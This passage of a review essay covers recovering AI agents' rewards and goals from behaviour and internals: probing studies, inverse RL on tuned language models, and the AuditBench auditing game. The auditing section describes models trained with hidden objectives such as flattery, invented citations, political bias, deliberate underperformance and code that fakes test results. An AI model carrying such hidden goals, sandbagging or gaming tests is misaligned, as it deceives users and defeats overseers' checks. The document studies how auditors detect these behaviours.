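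Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network choose a different move by editing the plan. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits to the agent channels 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits with the older linear probes. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but they did not exclude moves when it was pushing one.

The weights between the channels show how the network constructs a plan. It starts routes at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time in both directions. The weights for "right", for instance, copy an activation to the next square on the right, so they encode what a push to the right does. The activations are negative at walls and other obstacles. The same weights carry these negative values back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route replace it.

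This account led to a successful prediction. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and could not sustain very long routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained separately.

The weights that continue a route in a straight line are larger than those that turn it. An observer who saw the network choose the straighter of two equally long routes could attribute this to a small penalty for turning or to a tendency of the planner. The weights make the second explanation more plausible, because they act on each square while the route is still growing and do not add up penalties over finished routes. This is a modest example of how looking inside an agent could help separate its planner from its reward, although someone could still call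 the smaller weights a penalty.

None of these components is a reward function. In the corridor, the agent whose goal is the prize and the agent whose goal is to stop losing points both plan to keep going. A model of what each move does also doesn't specify what any outcome is worth. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied outputs an estimate of value alongside its next move, but the CoinRun results show that such an estimate can differ from what the agent pursues.

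Much of what the probes decode would also appear in behaviour. Bush and colleagues define the probes' correct answers by what the network goes on to do, so anyone who could run a copy of the network on the same level would see the route. A plan that the network drops before moving leaves no trace in its moves, but decoding that plan could show that the network considered a route and found it blocked.

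The model of moves might also be hard to recover from behaviour. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee that recovery is possible here, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a box in a corner can't be moved out. But the game is simple enough that a tester could learn a lot by adding walls and watching whether the network still tries to push boxes through them.

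### A language model in a grid world

Unlike these agents, a language model can take instructions from a user. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids made of text symbols. In the prompt, they explained the symbols and instructed the model to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and wrote out some reasoning before choosing each move.

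The prompt gave the model its goal, so the study examines the model's beliefs about the grid and its planned moves rather than inferring an unknown reward. Those beliefs and plans matter for inferring rewards because a wrong move could come from misreading the grid, planning badly or having a different goal.

The model's behaviour already suggests mistakes more than a different aim. The proportion of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. If the model had a hidden preference for the top of the grid, for example, reflecting the grid should have changed its performance.

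To decode what the model believed, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A small neural network did this with about 70% accuracy overall and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. The resulting maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal and many walls missing, but the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones. Overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

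Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best move on each decoded map and compared it with the model's actual move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure is hard to judge because they report no chance level for it. In an appendix, they report the reverse figure. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid for 7 × 7 grids, and 61.1% for 15 × 15 grids. Combining these rates with the overall accuracies gives the share of all moves that were right on both the decoded map and the true grid, on only one of them, or on neither.

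| Move is optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both the true grid and the decoded map | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The true grid only | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| The decoded map only | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

On the small grids, far more moves fit only the true layout than fit only the decoded map. On the large grids, the two counts are about equal. The model must often have had better information than the probe recovered, so some of the moves that fit only the decoded map could be cases where the probe's errors and the model's happened to match. A fairer test would compare each wrong move with maps that contained similar errors but came from other grids.

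Arghal and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty by considering the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then counted as optimal than on the true grid. But a move is more likely to be optimal for at least one position when more positions are considered, so the percentage of optimal moves would rise somewhat even if the extra positions were uninformative.

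To test whether the model used the decoded information, the researchers ran it on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the run on the first grid. They chose pairs of grids with no optimal move in common. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer at once always changed it when the activations were those for the grid's symbols or for the last position before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid's symbols is close to showing it the other grid, and replacing everything at the last position is close to copying the other answer. These results therefore do not establish that the model acts on the map that the probe decodes.

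The evidence for plans is similar. A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but much less than Bush and colleagues could read from the Sokoban network.

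A third probe estimated the number of steps to the goal. This is the closest the study comes to reading a value, because a state's value in these grids depends only on that distance. The estimates were off by about three steps on average and explained less than half of the variation in distance. Even perfect estimates would not show that the model values the goal.

The behaviour most relevant to rewards came from grids that contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. They conjecture that the task in the prompt conflicts with associations from the model's training, such as the link between keys and progress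 in games.

An observer using IRL might infer that the model has a small reward for keys. The same detours would make sense if keys had no reward value for the model but it believed it would need one, especially since the prompt for these grids explained at length how keys open doors. Decoding the model's beliefs could in principle help decide between these explanations, but the map probes had no category for keys or doors. A simpler first test would be to tell the model that the key has no use and see whether the detours stop.

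## Experiments on language models: recovering rewards and finding hidden objectives

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then tune it with rewards. An observer can sometimes obtain the model from both before and after the tuning, and comparing the two can reveal much more about the training reward than studying the finished model alone.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the old text plus the new token, so the observer always knows the transitions. The reward is missing, because most conversations have no equivalent of winning a game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers supply a reward by asking people to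 compare pairs of responses, fitting a reward model to their answers, and training the language model to score well on it.

### Calculating the training reward from output probabilities

Let x be a prompt, y a complete response and r(x, y) its reward. Write π_ref for the reference model, which is the model before tuning. The standard goal of tuning is a model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

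The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the tuned model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β makes the reward matter less, whereas in the Boltzmann rule of earlier sections a larger β made it matter more.

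To find the best policy, define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r in terms of π_r and π_ref. If we substitute that expression for r in the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_r)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when it is zero, which means that π = π_r. A model trained all the way to the optimum therefore satisfies

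r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the model has three possible responses. With β = 1, tuning changes the probabilities as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Training reward | Tuned model | log(tuned/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| Mild praise | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

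The last column is the training reward minus log Z, which is 1.03 here. A real model has too many possible responses to calculate Z, but Z is the same for every response to a prompt. An observer can therefore recover all the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, leaving only one constant per prompt unknown.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a constant. They prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy and predict the same human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the rule for noisy judges from an earlier section. The comparisons therefore do not determine the constants.

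The constants make no difference as long as the model can't choose its prompts. If the reward included a bonus of 5 for answering any question about poetry, the tuned model would give the same answers as it would without the bonus. The bonus would matter if the model could steer a conversation towards poetry.

The formula also applies only to complete responses. If developers rewarded individual tokens, any other way of dividing each response's total reward among its tokens would produce the same tuned model. This is another case of potential-based shaping. Each text can be written in only one order, so two such schemes always differ by the change in some potential from one token to the next.

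### When the formula fails

Training may stop before it reaches the optimum. If it stopped with the probabilities in the example at 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36, the formula would give gaps of 0.39 and 0.59 between neighbouring responses, when the true gaps are both 1. The network may also be unable to produce the optimal probabilities. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the assumption that the network can produce any set of probabilities. Finally, training adjusts the model only on the prompts it uses. On other prompts, the ratio depends on how the tuning generalised, which may have little to do with the reward model's scores.

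An auditor who doesn't know the reference model can get the reward badly wrong. Suppose the auditor guesses that the reference probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula then gives 0.58 for criticism, −0.03 for mild praise and −0.13 for flattery, which reverses the true order. For any reward r', the tuned model would be optimal if the reference model were proportional to π × exp(−r'/β). So without some knowledge of the reference model, the auditor can't rule out any reward, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't without some knowledge of the planner.

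When developers lack the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute on the responses that people preferred. The substitute is a sensible starting point for tuning, but an auditor who divided by its probabilities would get the wrong reward wherever they differed from the original model's. An auditor who doesn't know β can recover the reward only up to an unknown scale factor.

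Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula to do without a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts π to predict people's comparisons. Z cancels because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. They call β log(π/π_ref) the model's implicit reward.

This implicit reward can be arbitrary where there are few comparisons. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number doesn't change DPO's loss. Suppose people compared criticism only with flattery. Halving the probabilities of both, to about 0.09 and 0.26, would fit their answers equally well and leave 0.65 for mild praise. Mild praise, which nobody had judged, would then have the highest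 implicit reward, at 0.77 compared with 0.28 for flattery.

### Why the training reward need not be the model's goal

Even under ideal conditions, the calculation uses only output probabilities. The tuned model's probabilities are its policy, so they count as behaviour. The extra information comes from the reference model and from knowing how the developers trained the tuned model. The calculation recovers the training reward, which the finished network need not represent or pursue, as in the corridor example.

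The formula gives a reward for any two models, including models trained without one. If someone trains a model to imitate Victorian letters, the ratio of its probabilities to the original model's defines a reward for sounding Victorian. The new model is exactly optimal under that reward. This reward resembles the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which is 1 for whatever the agent does.

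In the poem example, one network might estimate how pleased the user will be with each response and choose accordingly. Another might have learned that compliments usually follow requests for feedback. If both networks give the same probabilities for every prompt, the formula assigns them the same reward, and only examining their internals could show which one estimates the user's pleasure.

### Recovering rewards from samples

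Many auditors can see a model's text but not its probabilities. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *IR³* that the text is enough in principle, given samples from both the tuned model and the reference model. For each prompt, they mix one response from the tuned model with four from the reference model and train a separate network to give the tuned model's response the highest score.

This recovers the reward because of Bayes' rule. The probability that a given response is the one from the tuned model is proportional to π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), since all other factors are the same for all five candidates. The best possible scores are therefore the logarithm of that ratio plus a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove that this constant is the only ambiguity, which agrees with the formula.

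They tested the method with five known reward models and Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The recovered rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true rewards in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.89.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. In their comparison of methods, GPT-4 preferred such a model's outputs to those of the original tuned model 48.1% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. It preferred the untuned model's outputs only 18.2% of the time. The KL divergence between the untuned model and the original tuned one was 0.0458. Retraining reduced this to 0.024, so by this measure the new model had covered only about half the distance. DPO, which recovers no separate reward, did slightly better on both measures.

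### Methods that keep only the order

Earlier work on language models used less of the available information. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic responses from the tuned model above toxic ones from the original. Their reward was a weighted sum of the original model's activations for each response. They used these activations only to describe the text, and did not look inside the tuned model.

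The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that they had captured the original reward. But the recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, and exact copies would have been equally accurate. The researchers had also sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic, which gave the method the distinction it was supposed to discover.

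Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of these rewards classified similarly well, but their scores differed noticeably. Three mainly penalised toxicity, three mainly rewarded its absence, and two favoured overall precision. The researchers consider this variety a strength because each reward could reflect a different human preference, and a developer could choose among them or combine them.

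However, the eight rewards are snapshots of one algorithm at different times, and nothing links them to different people. Much of the ambiguity is also avoidable. If β is 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the better of two responses by 2.7 when their rewards differ by 1, and by 7.4 when they differ by 2, so the tuned model's probabilities would show which gap was right. A method that uses only the order of the two rewards discards this information, much as a perfect judge's answers reveal less about the size of a gap than a noisy judge's.

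### Demanding more from the hard cases

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on "failures", pairs of responses that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They require the scores in ordinary pairs to differ by a margin M, with a larger margin for failures, and prove that this stricter requirement leaves a smaller set of possible rewards.

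The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the method rules out any real alternative. Suppose the ordinary margin M is 0.8 and the margin for failures is 1.6. Any reward that meets the ordinary margin on every pair will meet the stricter one if we double it. Doubling changes only the units, so every ranking of the responses that was possible before is still possible. If something else limits the size of the rewards, the stricter margin can exclude some rankings, but it might exclude the true one, because the true reward may have given two responses almost the same score. Like Ng and Russell's preference for the widest margin, the requirement comes from the algorithm's designers, not from the data.

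Patel and colleagues tested the method on four small models tuned to reduce toxicity, with 20,000 pairs of responses for each. They used the F1 score to measure how well each recovered reward classifies responses, where higher is better. They also used a version of the STARC distance from an earlier section to measure how far its scores are from the true reward's, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the results for the model with 410 million parameters.

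| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found by the method itself | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found by the method itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |

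The two versions that classified best were also the furthest from the true reward. (According to the paper's text, the self-supervised version had the smallest distance, but this contradicts the paper's table.) Shah and colleagues found a similar result in their grid worlds, where the inferred rewards were almost useless even when the agent's actions were predicted well. The versions that came closer to the true reward than ordinary IRL used extra information, namely correct toxicity labels, to identify the failures.

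A more practical test is to train an untuned model on the recovered reward. When Patel and colleagues did this, about 6% of the model's outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. In Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, the probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% before tuning to 6.2% with the recovered reward and 6.7% with the true one. Training their larger model on the true reward lowered the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so a recovered reward could match that result while containing very little information.

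A reward that is good enough for retraining can help a developer reproduce or repair a tuned model. But both studies considered a single property that the researchers already knew about, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss other preferences the model learned.

### Looking inside the recovered reward

Beigi and colleagues add an interpretability step that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues date the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024.

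Beigi and colleagues applied one to their recovered reward network. The network's last layer is a simple weighted sum, so they could split each score into contributions from individual features and look for features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of responses that exploited the reward. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including eight for wordy elaboration, six for repetition and five for unnecessary caveats. For a reward that favoured excessive caution, they found 19, many of them for stock refusals and hedging.

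They then retrained the model with a penalty on the features responsible. When the unwanted behaviour was excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the unwanted behaviour, so someone must already know what to look for.

The inspected network is separate from the tuned language model. It learned to imitate the difference between two models' outputs, so it contains no information about the tuned model beyond what those outputs contain. A feature for repetition explains part of the recovered score, but the tuned model may produce repetitive text by some other means. The autoencoder makes behavioural evidence easier to read, but it can't distinguish two tuned models that write the same text.

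### Auditing games

To test whether inspecting the tuned model itself helps, researchers have run auditing games, in which they give a model a secret behaviour and challenge others to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

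Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with an AI agent, which can start fresh every time. They also made many more models to investigate, so that the results would not depend on one secret.

Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. None readily discloses its behaviour when questioned, and within each half some models are more resistant to questioning than others.

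The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools, including chat alone.

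All 56 models display their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model in situations designed to bring it out. An auditor with unlimited prompts would therefore find every behaviour, so the benchmark tests the behavioural baseline in its practical form, by measuring success with a limited number of prompts. The auditor never has to choose between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. One of the 14 behaviours is described as secretly wanting users to become attached. An auditor who reported that the model steers conversations towards emotional connection would presumably succeed without establishing that it wants anything.

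### Inspection against better questions

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions were tools in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. These were black-box tools, meaning they worked only with inputs and outputs.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
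| Having the target write the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's response, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

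Two of the five white-box tools added a chosen direction to the target's activations, one intended to make the target more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. The other three showed the activations in readable form, as sparse autoencoder features, as the words an intermediate layer would predict, or as descriptions from an activation oracle, which is another model trained to answer questions about activations.

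Averaged over the five white-box tools, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the less resistant models trained on documents. On the less resistant models trained on conversations, the average differed from chat alone by less than a percentage point. On the more resistant models, the average was lower than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The sparse autoencoder and the word predictions gave little benefit in any group.

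The best of the black-box tools succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing plain text resembles how those models learned their behaviour. But on the more resistant models trained on conversations, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

The sparse autoencoder did help in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so it may not be a fair test of how well the tools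 work on unfamiliar models.

No white-box tool helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the target treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. The three white-box tools that display activations used recordings from 50 general prompts, which may contain little trace of a behaviour that depends on who the user is.

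### From a tool's output to a correct answer

Some tools that gave informative output in separate tests still failed to help the investigator. This happened with both black-box and white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues call it the tool-to-agent gap and identify several reasons for it.

One problem was that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. It could have the target continue plain text, but when it had to write the prompts itself, it never tried this in two thirds of runs. When it could choose the first words of the target's response, it often picked words the target would probably have used anyway. The same techniques did much better when a second model wrote the prompts, because this removed much of the problem.

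Misleading output also drew the investigator away from methods that worked. When the researchers pushed a target's activations towards honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. On the less resistant document-trained models, this made the investigator 11 points less successful than with chat alone. With the Petri transcripts, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that rarely came up in runs without them.

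Good evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries explicitly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

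A low score is therefore evidence about how well a tool works for one particular investigator, and a better investigator might have recognised the programming clue. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a technique is packaged for the investigator matters as much as the technique itself, though they add that packaging may matter less as agents become more capable. More capable agents could also make better use of black-box tools, so greater capability would not necessarily change which kind of tool performs better.

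None of the 13 sets of tools let the investigator compare the target with the same model before its training, which would make it possible to recover a training reward. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. Minder and colleagues also found that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. Behaviour that emerges from broader training may be harder to find this way.

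## Ambiguity in interpretability findings, and how to test them

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Similarly, many accounts of an agent's computation can fit the same recordings of its activations, and even the same results of interventions. An internal finding can rule out a reward only if the network would not have supported the opposite finding just as well.

### Decodable information and used information

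Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find what information is present in networks' activations. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call the results a rich catalogue, but they also warn that researchers need to think carefully about what the presence of information implies. It implies little about goals, because a network usually carries far more information about its input than it uses.

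If no two inputs give the same activations in some layer, the activations identify the input, so a complex enough probe can predict any property of the input from them perfectly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely meet this condition before any training, if we ignore rounding. Some probe could therefore read the value of any reward function that depends on the input from a network with random parameters, even though that network pursues no goal.

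Even a very simple probe can be misleading. Suppose a corridor network outputs "go" in both rooms and has an unused activation x, which is 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The formula 0.9 + 0.1x gives the prize-seeking agent's values for the two rooms (0.9 and 1), and −1.9 + 0.9x gives the values for the agent that loses 1 for every move (−1.9 and −1). Both probes are linear and perfectly accurate, but neither is evidence of what the network pursues.

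Sutter and colleagues describe several attempts to stop probes from computing something that the network itself doesn't compute, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy. They say researchers never settled how to do this. The more common remedy is to intervene on the activations, but a null result isn't conclusive either. Copying activations at a single layer failed to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves in the grid world, possibly because other layers supplied the same information.

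### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability lead to a unique explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit.

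They tested two strategies. One locates circuits before interpreting them. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and kept the ones that made no mistakes. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons that feed into it.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. Researchers test the chosen neurons with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but overwrite those neurons with their activations from another input. The network's output should then match the algorithm's output when the corresponding step takes its value from the other input. The proportion of interventions in which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

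| Strategy | Criterion | Explanations with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | The circuit computes XOR on its own | 85 circuits |
| Location first | Logic gates fit the circuit's activations | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, about 45,500 in total |
| Algorithm first | Every interchange intervention has the predicted effect | 159 ways of locating two algorithms in the network |

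Méloux and colleagues tried only the two algorithms in the last row in this example, and both had perfect matches. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second.

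Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

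Their networks are tiny, and they acknowledge that language models might behave differently. Later work on larger models has also found several circuits for one behaviour.

A network's internals can be informative even when its circuit is ambiguous. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that all tracked with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. It measured the smallest set of units that carried this information, using a threshold of 0.9 for the success of interchange interventions. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This size is well defined for each network even if several sets share it, and accuracy alone would not have revealed it. However, it only describes how a network computes an answer, which is far from enough to identify a reward function.

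### Matching a network to a proposed algorithm

Larger networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that recombines a layer's activations into new variables. They assign some of these variables to each step of the proposed algorithm, overwrite them with values from another input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the network responds to such changes the way the algorithm would, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

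Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network's layers offer enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
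- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network do the same. The map then contains the algorithm, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner contains the whole policy. A researcher could use such a map to match the same network to both a planner that seeks the prize and a planner that avoids a penalty for each move.

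The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout the model's training.

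The test can fail if the map must be linear. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the language model's own performance and came close to 100% only after full training. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer, which helped to locate the computation. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

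Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false positives. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Overwriting the combination then makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the neuron.

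The same thing could happen to a claim about an agent's goal. Suppose an agent in a corridor always walks out, whether or not there is a prize at the exit. One activation, p, is 3 when there is a prize and −3 when there isn't, but no later computation uses it. Another, m, is always 1, and the agent walks out whenever m is positive. A linear map converts p and m into their sum and their difference (p − m), which are 4 and 2 when there is a prize. Without a prize, the sum would be −2. If a researcher leaves the prize in place, overwrites the sum with −2 and keeps the difference at 2, converting back gives p = 0 and m = −2, so the agent stays. This would suggest that the agent was walking out to get the prize, even though it still walks out when the prize is actually removed.

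*Parasite Features* reports real examples in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

Philosophers have long faced a similar difficulty. If any mapping counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with names supports this. When they trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, its accuracy was low. A test on new examples of the same kind would have missed the failure, since their maps often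 did well on those.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually rank candidate circuits by faithfulness, which measures how closely the model's outputs stay the same when only the circuit works normally. To test this, they replace all signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or signals recorded on another prompt (resampling).

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that this score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. Suppose a good circuit needs a steady signal of 1 from another part of the network, and fails when that signal is replaced with zero. A cruder circuit that doesn't need the signal and matches the full model on 80% of prompts then scores higher. Under resampling the signal would still be 1, and the good circuit would score higher. The paper calls this problem context distortion. Resampling can also cause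 it, when a signal that suits one prompt disrupts the circuit on another.

They compared each circuit's faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts with its behaviour on another 100. They measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer under resampling, or, in one task, a correct answer. The circuits were found by four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. The table shows how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse. The losses are the average differences in behaviour in those cases, in percentage points.

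| Search method | Wrong choice, resampling | Loss | Wrong choice, zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
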